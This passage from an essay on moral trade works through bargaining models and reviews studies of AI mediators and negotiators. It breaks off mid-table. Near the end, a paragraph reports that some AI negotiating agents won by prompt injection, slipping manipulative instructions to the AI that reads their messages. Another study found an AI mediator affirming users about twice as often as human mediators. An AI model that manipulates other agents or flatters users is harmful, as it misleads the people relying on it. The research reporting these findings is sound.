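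A smaller change in Paul's values would instead have made the deal more valuable. Growing sympathy for the other person's cause increases the gains from trade until it makes the trade unnecessary. If Paul came to value the diet at 2.9, that would still be less than the 3 he loses by giving up meat, so he would go on eating meat unless Victoria donated. But the deal would now be worth 8 − 3 + 2.9 = 7.9 to him, up from 5, and still 6 to her. At 3.1, he would give up meat anyway. He would still like the donation, but Victoria would have nothing to gain by offering it.

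Sympathy also weakens counterfactual trust, Victoria's confidence that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. If she thinks he would have with probability *p*, her expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 4, which is positive only if *p* is below 60 percent. Ord observes that trade between friends often has this problem, because friends already want each other to get what they want. Someone in Paul's position might even hide a change of heart so that the donations continue. Convergence can therefore end a deal that would still produce gains.

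Agreement can also do harm if people agree on something false. Forethought expects a minority who care about digital beings could pay everyone else to treat those beings well, so long as good treatment is cheap. Suppose the minority own 5 percent of all resources and treating digital beings well would cost the other owners 1 percent of theirs. The minority could cover the full cost with about a fifth of what they own. If reflection persuaded the minority to share the majority's indifference, nobody would make the offer, and if digital beings do matter, the world would be worse than it was with disagreement and trade.

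### Goods that everyone values a little

In a large group, even very weak agreement can produce enormous gains. A moral public good is something, such as an end to factory farming, that many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for it. Forethought takes the term from Paul Christiano and traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. It quotes a 1962 passage in which Friedman suggested that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but less willing without that assurance.

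Forethought imagines a society of a million people, each of whom owns a distant galaxy. Each person can spend their resources on something only they value, such as simulations of themselves, or on something everyone values, such as civilisations full of happy people. Each person values a unit of the shared good only a thousandth as much as a unit of their private good.

In general, suppose *N* people each have one unit of resources to spend. A unit of the private good is worth 1 to its owner and nothing to anyone else. A unit of the shared good is worth *m* to everyone. If *m* is below 1, people acting alone spend everything on their private goods and get 1 each. If they all agree to fund the shared good, there are *N* units of it, worth *mN* to each person. The deal multiplies everyone's value by *mN*, so it is worth making if *mN* is more than 1.

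With a million people and *m* at 0.001, the value each person gets rises from 1 to 1,000. For two people with linear values and a hybrid good, a deal could at most double the value each had. The table shows how the result for the million people changes as they come to care more about the shared good.

| Value of the shared good (*m*) | Each person's value when all act alone | Each person's value if all fund the shared good | Gain from a deal |
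|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 500,000 | 499,999 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 990,000 | 989,999 |
| 1.01 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,000 | 0 |

The gain keeps growing until *m* reaches 1. Above 1, everyone prefers to fund the shared good even without a deal, so a deal adds nothing. Paul's change of heart about meat followed the same pattern on a small scale.

In each of the last four rows, all million galaxies go to the shared good if the deals succeed. In a society that can make and keep such deals, reflection that made people a hundred times more altruistic, raising *m* from 0.001 to 0.1, would not change what they built. Forethought concludes that how much people care about shared goals may matter less than what those goals are. A large group might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature preserves that do nobody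 any good. By some people's values, it would have been better if the members had failed to agree and used the resources for themselves.

The gains also depend on how many people share the same goal. If the million people split into ten equal groups, each with its own shared good and no interest in the others', the multiplier falls from 1,000 to 100. If they split into a thousand groups, it falls to 1, and cooperation gains them nothing. Reflection that led people to agree on a common goal would therefore enlarge the gains, as long as they still cared more about their private goods than about that goal.

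People may fund a goal other than the one most of them share. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit spent on copies of themselves at 1, on their nation at 0.01, and on a universal good at 0.0001. In the example, the world has 10 billion people, a billion of whom are nationalists for the same nation. Cooperating with fellow nationalists multiplies 0.01 by a billion, which makes 10 million, while cooperating with everyone multiplies 0.0001 by 10 billion, which makes 1 million. The nationalist will therefore prefer to cooperate with fellow nationalists, even though everyone places some value on the universal good.

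### Who controls the resources

Forethought also gives a more detailed example with 10 billion people and total wealth of $100 trillion. People value basics, such as food and shelter, with diminishing returns. They value simulations of themselves and the shared good linearly, but give the shared good very little weight. If a person spends *x* dollars on basics and *y* on simulations, and everyone together spends *g* on the shared good, that person's value is √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*.

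| Who decides | Basics | Simulations of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations always adds 0.025 to a person's value. A dollar spent on basics adds more than that until a person has spent $400 on them, so a person acting alone buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on simulations. With coordination, each person who contributes a dollar to the shared good can count on 10 billion dollars going to it, which adds 0.05 to that person's value. This is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so nobody buys simulations. It is also more than another dollar of basics adds once a person has spent $100 on them, so everyone spends $100 on basics and contributes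 the other $9,900 of their $10,000.

Coordination changes almost all spending, but the gain is modest. Without it, each person gets 20 from basics and 240 from simulations, or 260 in total. With it, each gets 10 from basics and 495 from the shared good, or 505 in total. Each person's total does not quite double because people value simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good, and only 10 billion people share its cost. If there were fewer than 5 billion people, they would not fund the shared good at all.

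Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. It uses the argument to recommend distributing power widely, because a dictator with the same values would have nobody to trade with and would spend almost everything on copies of the dictator.

### Free riders

These deals are hard to make because people benefit from a shared good whether or not they pay for it. Suppose one person in the society of a million holds back while everyone else funds the shared good. That person gets 999.999 from the others' spending and 1 from their own private good, for a total of almost 1,001, compared with 1,000 if they had paid. Everyone has the same reason to hold back, and if they all do, each gets 1.

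In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls such cases Contributor's Dilemmas. His solutions include political ones, which change people's circumstances, such as taxes that people cannot avoid paying, and moral ones, which change the people themselves. People might become trustworthy, reluctant to free-ride, unwilling to do what they could not rationally want everyone to do, or altruistic enough to contribute.

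Reflection could make people more trustworthy, more altruistic, or more reluctant to free-ride, and each change would affect trade differently. If people became trustworthy, each could promise to contribute to a shared benefit on condition that everyone else promised too, and the group would gain through that agreement. Parfit warns, however, that it is hard to get everyone in a large group to promise. If people became altruistic enough, they would contribute without an agreement, leaving no gains to be had from trade. Reluctance to free-ride helps only among people who already have some assurance that many others will do their share.

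Forethought modelled a voluntary contract that does not need everyone to sign. Each signatory pays $1 towards the shared good, but only if at least 90 percent of people sign. With 1,000 people and *m* at 0.01, 900 signatures would raise $900, which is worth $9 to each person. Someone whose signature is needed to reach 900 therefore gains $8 by signing, while someone who signs when enough others already have loses $1. Weighing these chances, each person would sign with a probability of about 89.5 percent, and the contract would take effect only about a third of the time. It is also possible that nobody signs, because a single signature achieves nothing.

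The contract succeeds more often when people care more. In a population of 100 million, it succeeds 99 percent of the time if *m* is 0.001. If *m* is 0.00001, it succeeds only 0.001 percent of the time, even though each signatory would receive $900 worth of benefit for $1. Partial convergence can therefore both increase the potential gains and make people more likely to realise them.

A contract that required every signature would remove the temptation to let others pay, but one stubborn or misjudged person could then block the whole deal. Superintelligent AI might solve this by working out exactly who values the good and offering a contract only to them. But Forethought argues that people who expected such an offer could change their own values so that they no longer cared about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and the others would pay for what they had originally wanted,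 but if everyone did this, nobody would pay.

This gives people a reason to steer their reflection away from agreement. A person could avoid the arguments that would make them care about a shared good, or ask an AI to talk them out of caring. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever valued the good, if this could be checked. But people might then race to change their values before the organiser made that promise. Forethought suspects that the problem may have no voluntary solution, and for now prefers governments that tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. A drawback is that some people will pay for things they do not value.

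### When cooperation changes little

The case for these deals depends on how people trade off shared goods against private ones. Forethought tried several other kinds of preference and found none in which coordination reduced spending on shared goods. For some, coordination made no difference, and for some, spreading resources among more people made matters worse.

Suppose that each person values the first unit they keep at 1, any further unit they keep at 0, and each unit of the shared good at 0.05. There are 100 units in total. One person who owned everything would keep 1 and give 99 to the shared good. If ten people owned 10 units each, each would keep 1 and together they would give only 90. Coordination would not lead them to give more, because if all ten gave up their last unit, each would lose 1 in value and gain only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

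Spreading resources among people who can't coordinate can also reduce spending on shared goods when private wants have diminishing returns but never run out. A very rich person has already met their most pressing private wants and is readier to spend the next dollar on something else. When many people each own a little, together they have more of these pressing wants to meet first. In the examples that Forethought solved with smoothly diminishing returns on both kinds of good, a group that could coordinate spent the most on the shared good, a single owner spent less, and a group that could not coordinate spent the least.

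The result also fails for people who spend a fixed share of their resources on shared goods, whatever the price. Someone who always gives away 5 percent would not give more if a deal made each dollar do a million times as much good. Forethought thinks people typically behave this way today, since they rarely give much more when they learn that some charities are far more effective than they had believed. Reflection might lead such people to give more if it raised the share they thought they should give.

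## When reflection makes differing values clearer

Even if people still disagree after reflecting, they can make better deals when they know more clearly what they want. When Victoria asked Paul to eat a vegetarian diet and he asked for 1 percent of her income, neither had worked out which parts of the bargain mattered most.

### A narrower deal

Suppose an AI helps Victoria work out what bothers her about Paul's diet. It tells her how farmers keep each kind of animal and how many of each die to produce a given amount of meat, and it asks what she would choose if Paul gave up only some kinds. Paul separately works out what he would miss. In the original deal, Paul giving up meat was worth 10 to Victoria and left him 3 worse off. The table divides those totals by kind of meat, again with invented numbers.

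| What Paul gives up | Worth to Victoria | Cost to Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 6 | 0.5 |
| Pork | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Beef | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fish | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| All four | 10 | 3 |

Chicken and pork account for 9.5 of Victoria's 10 but only 1 of Paul's 3. He could give up just those two in return for four fifths of the donation. The whole donation is worth 8 to him and costs her 4, so four fifths is worth 6.4 to him and costs her 3.2. Victoria would gain 9.5 − 3.2 = 6.3, up from 6. Paul would gain 6.4 − 1 = 5.4, up from 5. Neither has changed their values, so each can judge both deals by the same standard.

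Victoria could also ask Paul to give up beef, but she would have to make up for his loss of 0.8 with another tenth of the donation. She would lose 0.4 to gain something she values at 0.3. Fish would be an even worse trade for her. When the only question was whether Paul should eat meat, they couldn't leave these items out. Splitting the question into four lets them trade only where she cares a lot and he cares little.

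Victoria may also find an easier way to do her part. If she realised that she would hardly notice a donation taken from her yearly bonus, her loss from giving the full amount might fall from 4 to 2. The same narrow deal would then give her 9.5 − 1.6 = 7.9.

Clarification doesn't guarantee that both of them will do better than before. With the original costs, the narrow deal beats the old one for both only if Victoria gives between three quarters and seven eighths of the donation. If Paul insisted on the full donation, he would gain 7 and she would gain 5.5. She would still prefer that to no deal, but she would have gained more from the old deal, before either of them looked closely at the diet.

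### Conflicts that people misperceive

To find such a deal, people need to know their own priorities, and somebody has to see how these differ from the other side's. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies comparing what negotiators believed about each other's interests with how well they did. Most began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who understood the other side better got better results, and those who learned about its interests early earned more than those who learned late. Most of the learning happened in the first few minutes.

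The studies distinguished two mistakes, which appeared to be unrelated. One is to assume that every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Paul would make this mistake if he assumed that Victoria cared most about fish because fish was what he would most hate to give up. The other is to overlook an issue on which both sides want the same thing. For instance, Rebecca and Christopher might both prefer a malaria charity to Oxfam but send their $2,000 to Oxfam because each thinks the other insists on it. A substantial number of negotiators made this second mistake.

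In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases* (1990), Thompson and Hastie analysed what negotiators said as they thought aloud. They concluded that a novice's mistaken beliefs need not do harm if the novice discovers the mistakes early. Many negotiators do not discover them early. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often reach agreements that fail to use interests they share.

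These experiments were about negotiation in general. Asking which concession the other side would mind least may be harder in a moral dispute, because the question can sound like an offer to excuse a wrong.

People who don't trust each other enough to answer such questions can still learn from offers. In *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) studied offers that cover several issues at once as a way for low-trust negotiators to reach joint gains. Victoria could offer Paul a choice between two packages, each worth 6.3 to her. In the first, he gives up chicken and pork for 80 percent of the donation. In the second, he gives up all meat for 92.5 percent. The first is worth 5.4 to him and the second 4.4, so he picks the first. She learns from his choice that he cares about keeping beef and fish, and he doesn't have to tell her how much.

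### Searching for hybrid goods

Clearer values also make it easier to search for a hybrid good, because a party can rate a proposal only if it knows what it values. There may be a good hybrid that no one has thought of yet.

In a simple model, considering more projects makes the two parties much more likely to find one they both value highly. Suppose each party is equally likely to score a project anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is as good as its own favourite, and the two parties' scores are unrelated. On average, one project in 100 will score at least 0.9 with both. The chance of finding at least one is about 10 percent among 10 candidates, 63 percent among 100, and almost 100 percent among 1,000. An AI that can easily invent and assess a thousand projects would therefore find deals that two people with a short list would probably miss.

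The search becomes much harder if the parties want very specific things. If only one project in 1,000 scored 0.9 with each party, only one in a million would score that with both. The parties would then need a million candidates for the same 63 percent chance. Clarifying values can help with this problem, but it can also cause it, since people who examine what they mean by happiness may end up wanting something much more specific.

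Reflection can also reveal differences in values that a broad description hides. Two groups might say they want more galaxies, but further questioning might show that one wants its resources soon, to help people alive today, while the other doesn't mind waiting. One might also be more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Forethought expects differences over timing and risk to remain grounds for trade even in a technologically mature society.

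### Compromises that fail on inspection

Reflection can also show that a promising deal was never good for either side. Suppose the group that values bliss and the group that values wisdom both believe that a society of blissful sages would be 90 percent as good as their own favourite. The first group then decides that wisdom involves too much doubt and grief for the sages to be blissful, and the second decides that constant bliss would leave the sages little to apply their wisdom to. If each group now thinks this society would be only 40 percent as good as its favourite, pooling their two units of resources to create it would give each group a value of 0.8, compared with 1 from spending its own unit alone.

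Clarification has prevented a deal that seemed to offer each group a gain of 0.8 but would have left each 0.2 worse off. Someone who counted only the deals made would wrongly record this as a failure.

Forethought gives a reason to expect more of these cases as technology improves. People who value pleasure and people who value satisfying preferences both favour better health today. With far greater power to shape lives, the first group might create undifferentiated bliss in which people have few meaningful preferences. The two groups agree now partly because neither can yet pursue its aim very precisely.

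Vague wording can hide a disagreement. An animal advocate and a farmer might both sign a pledge to support "humane farming", although she expects it to end intensive farming and he expects it to change the labels. Asking each of them which practices would have to stop would reveal the dispute. They could then bargain over the practices one at a time.

### AI mediators and negotiators

Researchers have tested AI mediators and negotiators mainly on consumer disputes, trading games and household quarrels, rather than moral trades. Some studies measured joint gains, while others measured only whether people agreed or felt prepared.

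*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) measured joint gains in a role-played dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. All 164 human disputants played the seller against an AI buyer, and each divided 100 points among the issues. On average, they gave 39 points to avoiding a refund and 30 to having the buyer's review removed. The AI buyer gave 57 to the refund and 14 to keeping its review. With these weights, swapping a refund for the review's removal is worth 57 + 30 = 87 points in total, compared with 39 + 14 = 53 if the seller keeps the money and the buyer keeps the review up.

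Pairs of disputants had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Its advantage over them in joint points seemed to grow as the two sides' priorities differed more, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056). Disputants walked away without a deal in 47 percent of cases with an AI mediator, 54 percent with none and 58 percent with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

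The result is encouraging for clarification, because the AI seemed to help most where there was most to trade. But the mediators could see both sides' priorities, which people often hide in real bargaining. The joint score also adds up the two sides' points, which requires a common unit that different moral views may not have. When participants restated their priorities afterwards, the correlation with their earlier answers was only 0.58, so a deal that suited the first answers might not have suited the second.

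*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment on joint gains, in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew only their own values for the chips. In separate games, they could use an AI adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved about 54 percent of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The adviser and the coach made little difference.

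The adviser, coach and delegate all used the same model. Players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades, such as swapping one chip for one chip. The time limit may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took about 10 seconds of that. Even so, 44 percent said they would choose the adviser for another game, and only 19 percent said they would choose the delegate.

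In the chip game, each player's values were fixed, so rejecting a profitable offer was a mistake. In a moral trade, someone who rejects an AI's proposal may have noticed that the AI misunderstood what they care about. Letting the AI decide would prevent mistaken rejections, but it would also remove the person's chance to correct the AI.

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by 253 contestants. In negotiations with several issues, agents with warmer instructions created more joint value, mainly because they reached more deals. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on the value created, so there is no sign that it helped agents find better exchanges.

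In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real possessions for 69 Anthropic employees. The AI model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than 10 minutes about what they might buy and sell. The agents then bargained without consulting them again, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic recorded deals, prices and satisfaction, but not joint gains. One agent correctly worked out a participant's taste but not what he needed, and bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

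Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, had 38 students prepare for a dispute with imaginary roommates over chores, noise and guests. Each talked for 8 to 10 minutes with an AI or a professional mediator. The AI's error in inferring their preferences was 36 percent lower than the human mediators'. Both groups became more confident of an outcome that would be good for everyone, but neither felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side. No negotiation followed, so the experiment did not measure joint gains.

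The study also showed one way AI help could make trade harder. The AI affirmed what the students said in 37 percent of its messages, about twice the human rate. Students who talked to it came to rate the disputed issues as slightly more important on average, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. Someone who finishes preparing convinced that every issue matters has fewer concessions that are easy to make. With revised instructions, the AI's rate of affirmation fell to 17 percent.

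The Habermas Machine is an AI system that looks for common ground by drafting statements for a divided group to endorse. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it found common ground more successfully than human mediators did. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred its statements. These results measure agreement with a text. They do not show gains from trade, because nobody gave up one thing in return for another. A system that looks for common ground may even miss the differences that would make a trade possible.

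### Private knowledge and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

People who know exactly what a concession is worth to them can also choose exactly how far to misstate its value. Suppose Victoria would donate up to $600 for a change in Paul's diet, and Paul would accept as little as $400. A mediator asks both for their limits and sets the donation halfway between them. If both are honest, she donates $500 and each is $100 better off than without a deal. If she claims her limit is $500, she donates only $450. But if she claims $480 and he claims to need $520, the mediator finds no deal, and they lose the whole $200 of gains.

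The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each privately knows what the item is worth to them, and neither's value gives any clue to the other's. Each value could lie anywhere within a known range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal would be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen if it must also give both people a reason to be honest, leave neither expecting to lose by taking part, and use no outside money (Liu, Qin and colleagues, *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, 2026).

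Victoria and Paul fit the theorem if each of them values every extra dollar of the donation equally. But if both knew that Paul would accept half the donation and that Victoria would give all of it, the ranges would not overlap. They could then fix the price at three quarters of the donation, and neither could gain by lying because the price would not depend on what they said.

Liu and colleagues proved that when the theorem does apply, the best feasible procedure always preserves at least half of the possible gains, and in the worst cases only half. The table uses their formulas to show the two people's average combined gain in two invented cases, where each person's figure is equally likely to be anywhere in its range.

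| Most that Victoria would donate | Least that Paul would accept | Neither knows their own figure | Both know and are honest | Both know and could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1,000 | $0 to $1,000 | $0 | $167 | $141 |
| $500 to $1,500 | $0 to $1,000 | $500 | $521 | $473 |

In the first case, people who don't know their own figures can only go by the averages, which are both $500, so a deal has no expected gain. Clarification lets them identify the worthwhile deals. But to give them a reason to report their figures honestly, even the best procedure must reject any deal in which Victoria's figure is less than $250 above Paul's. Together they still gain $141 on average.

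In the second case, clarifying their values lowers their average gain. Before reflecting, they would always make the deal, because her average valuation is $1,000 and his is $500, for an average gain of $500. Reflection raises the potential gain to $521 by letting them avoid the few bad deals. But each now has a reason to hide their valuation, and even the best procedure achieves only $473. They would have gained more, on average, by committing to a deal before they reflected.

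### What AI can and cannot remove

AI can make deals much easier to find and draft. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent skipped substantive preparation in civil cases and 61 percent did so in family cases. An AI could prepare all the parties at the same time. Forethought expects that superintelligent delegates would make transaction costs very small compared with the gains.

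People still have a reason to lie when negotiation is easier. The theorem covers any AI mediator that knows only what people tell it. A mediator could do better by working out people's values from other evidence. Bergen and Kraus's system tried to do this from conversation, but the students in their study had little reason to deceive it. People might rehearse their answers if they expected an AI to use those answers to set a price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that even the strongest AI negotiators it tested left some gains unrealised.

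AI could help more by making it easier to bring many traders together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a method that the economist Preston McAfee proposed in 1992 for markets with many buyers and sellers. The organiser works out which trades are worthwhile, drops at most one of them, the least valuable, and uses the excluded bids to set prices for the rest. Traders have no reason to lie, because their own bids don't set the prices they pay or receive.

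A market of this kind might suit Ord's proposal for a website that cancels opposing donations. For example, a donor could offer to withdraw a dollar for every 80 cents the other side withdraws. If only two donors used the site, each would have a reason to demand a better rate than they needed. An outside sponsor could also use a subsidy to give just two people a reason to be honest, but in the first case in the table the subsidy would have to average $167, as much as the whole gain from trade.

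AI agents also bring problems. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some agents did well through prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message to manipulate the AI that reads it. In Anthropic's market, a stronger model got $2.68 more on average when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one, and the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. A party with a better AI might similarly take most of the gains that clarifying values makes possible.

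Clarification can also weaken counterfactual trust. Once Victoria learns how little Paul minds giving up chicken and pork, she may suspect that he would soon have given them up anyway. At four fifths of the donation, the narrow deal is worth making for her only if she thinks the chance that he would have done so is below about 66 percent. Paul therefore has a reason to hide how easy the change would be, although they both need to know this to find the better deal.

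## Deals that depend on error or uncertainty

Some deals exist only because the parties have the facts wrong, or because nobody yet knows the answer to a question. When AI-assisted reflection corrects the error or answers the question, the deal disappears. This is regrettable only if the deal would really have left both sides better off.

### Agreement based on conflicting predictions

Suppose Rebecca and Christopher both support a five-year trial of the gun-control bill in one state. Rebecca is 80 percent sure that the trial will discredit gun control for good, and Christopher is 80 percent sure that it will win the public over. Each scores victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and without the trial each expects an even chance of victory, worth 0.5. Both therefore value the trial at 0.8 and expect to gain 0.3. But only one of them can win, so if they shared a forecast, their expected scores would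 add up to 1 and they could not both expect more than 0.5.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it spurious unanimity when people prefer the same option for different reasons. In his example, an international organisation is willing to pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour that is modernising fast. One group in the poor country wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end the old way of life. Everyone else there wants it because they expect a little extra convenience and no change to the old ways. Mongin argues that the organisation should give this unanimous support no weight, even though everyone is rational, because the two groups' reasons conflict.

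If an AI gave everyone an accurate forecast, one group would stop supporting the bridge. That group would avoid a bad deal, but the other group would lose a bridge that would have done what the group hoped. Correcting the error can therefore leave one side worse off, but it does not remove a shared gain, because the deal would not have benefited both groups.

### Why an opponent's willingness to bet is a warning

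People who know that others have private information should be wary when those others want to bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under some conditions this wariness prevents new private information from leading to any trade that anyone expects to gain from. They assume that nobody likes risk for its own sake and that, before receiving the information, people have already made every trade that would benefit them all. People may disagree about how the world is, but they agree on how to interpret the information. It is also common knowledge that everyone accepts the proposed trade, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

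Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet, which the table changes to a bet on the gun bill. Rebecca wins $1 from Christopher if the bill fails and pays him $1 if it passes. A private poll has one of five possible results, and Rebecca and Christopher have each heard only part of what it found.

| Poll result | Chance of this result and the bill failing | Chance of this result and the bill passing | What Rebecca has heard | What Christopher has heard |
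|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the result is 3. Rebecca has heard that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the bill is twice as likely to fail as to pass. Christopher has heard that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the bill is twice as likely to pass as to fail. If neither thinks any further, both will take the bet.

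But each can learn from the other's acceptance. Christopher would refuse if he knew that the result was 1, because the bill would probably fail. So if Rebecca had heard "1 or 2" and he accepted, she could infer that the result was 2, which favours him, and she would refuse. She would also refuse if she had heard "5". So if Christopher had heard "4 or 5" and she accepted, he could infer that the result was 4, which favours her, and he would refuse. Both would accept only if the result was 3, where the odds are even. The bet is then worth nothing to either of them, and anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will turn it down.

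The theorem does not rule out moral trade. Victoria and Paul had not already made every trade that would benefit them both, and their deal depends on their values rather than on a prediction. The theorem also does not imply that shared evidence will end all factual disagreement. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) take the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that people's beliefs continue to differ.

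### A test for spurious gains

Gilboa and colleagues propose a test that separates bets from other deals. A deal passes if everyone involved prefers it and they would all still prefer it under at least one shared set of probabilities. In one of their examples, two people each bet $1 on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the chance is two thirds and the other one third, so each expects to end up with about $1.33 of the $2. The bet fails the test because no shared probability would lead both to expect more than $1.

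People with different beliefs can make a deal that doesn't depend on their disagreement. Agnes has an idea for a company that would net $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30 percent, but he doesn't mind risk, and he invests the $1 million in return for half the profit. They would both still want the deal if Barry were as optimistic as Agnes, because it lets them share the risk.

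Victoria and Paul's deal passes the test too, even if they disagree about how many animals his diet would spare, because he would accept it whatever the number. An AI mediator could apply the test without asking for anyone's forecasts, knowing only the terms of the deal and how each party values the possible results.

The test is deliberately lenient because it does not require the shared belief to be true. Rebecca and Christopher's joint gift to Oxfam passes because both would want it if Oxfam's work were effective. If they learned that the project they planned to fund did nothing, they would drop the deal, and neither would have reason to regret it.

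People can even agree on a belief that their combined evidence contradicts. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. Both say the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each must have drawn a white ball and assumed the other drew a black one, so the number is actually two. An AI that pooled their evidence would correct them both.

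In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson later argued that the test may be too narrow for people who do not think in precise probabilities.

A harder question is whether moral views should count as beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues accept trades based on tastes because tastes cannot be wrong. But if there is a moral truth about animals, Victoria and Paul can't both be right about them. Ord thinks this makes no difference to the theory of moral trade, since people also trade because their beliefs differ, as they do in the stock market. But it could affect whether the gains are real, because some stock-market trades are simply bets. Victoria and Paul's deal differs from a bet because neither needs the other to be wrong to gain. Someone who cared about both animals and the poor could approve of the whole exchange, whereas two people with the same forecast could not both expect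 to win a bet against each other.

### Errors that prevent deals

Errors can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In Ord's calculation, Rebecca and Christopher could still trade when each thought their own campaign was twice as effective as the other's, but greater overconfidence makes the deal harder. If each thinks their own campaign is *k* times as effective, each expects the other's $1,000 to cancel only 1,000/*k* dollars of their own gift. Each then values the two gifts together as much as an unopposed gift of 1,000 × (1 − 1/*k*) dollars to their own campaign, and will agree to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam only if they value that more.

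| How many times as effective each thinks their own campaign is | What the two opposed gifts are worth to each | How good a dollar to Oxfam must be, compared with one to their own campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | Any good at all |
| 2 | $500 | More than 25% as good |
| 5 | $800 | More than 40% as good |
| 10 | $900 | More than 45% as good |

Suppose two donors each plan to give $1,000 to opposing campaigns, but could agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does 30 percent as much good as a dollar to their own campaign, so they value the $2,000 to Oxfam at $600. They will make the deal if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, because they then value the net effect of both campaigns at $500. They won't if each thinks it is five times as effective, which raises that value to $800. They can't both be right about whose campaign is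 more effective, and Ord suggests that one reason for the error is that people find their own side's arguments stronger, so they expect those arguments to persuade more people.

Good evidence about lobbying would make the deal possible again, even if it showed that one campaign was much more effective. Suppose both learn that a dollar to gun rights has five times the effect of a dollar to gun control. Rebecca could agree to withdraw $200 if Christopher withdrew his whole $1,000. The balance between the campaigns would stay the same, she would still give $800 to gun rights, and Oxfam would receive $1,200. Both would gain as long as they saw any good in Oxfam's work.

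Overconfidence can also keep rivals from compromising. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. In Tomasik's contest over the future, each side values winning at 100 and a compromise at about 60. If each side thought it had a 70 percent chance of winning, both would prefer to fight. If they agreed that the odds were even, fighting would be worth 50 to each, about 10 less than the compromise. Forethought considers AI well suited to resolving clear factual and logical disagreements like these.

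### Insurance against an answer

Answering an open question can destroy real gains from trade. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed this with people who own claims to corn that pay out under different conditions. If everyone learns before trading which conditions will occur, some claims become valuable and others worthless, and it is too late to share the risk. People who dislike risk would therefore pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk sharing with private and public information*, call it the conventional view that better information makes opportunities for insurance disappear.

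The same can happen with a moral question. Suppose one group funds hospitals and another protects forests. Each has 16 units of resources, and another 128 will go to whichever group has the better moral claim. The forest group's ancestors owned the 128 units until they were stolen, but the hospital group needs them more today. Nobody knows whether the old injustice outweighs the present need. Both groups will accept the result of AI-assisted reflection, and each thinks it has an even chance of winning. The value each group gets from its resources rises with their square root.

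| What the groups do | Value to a group if its claim wins | Value to a group if its claim loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer first | √144 = 12 | √16 = 4 | 8 |
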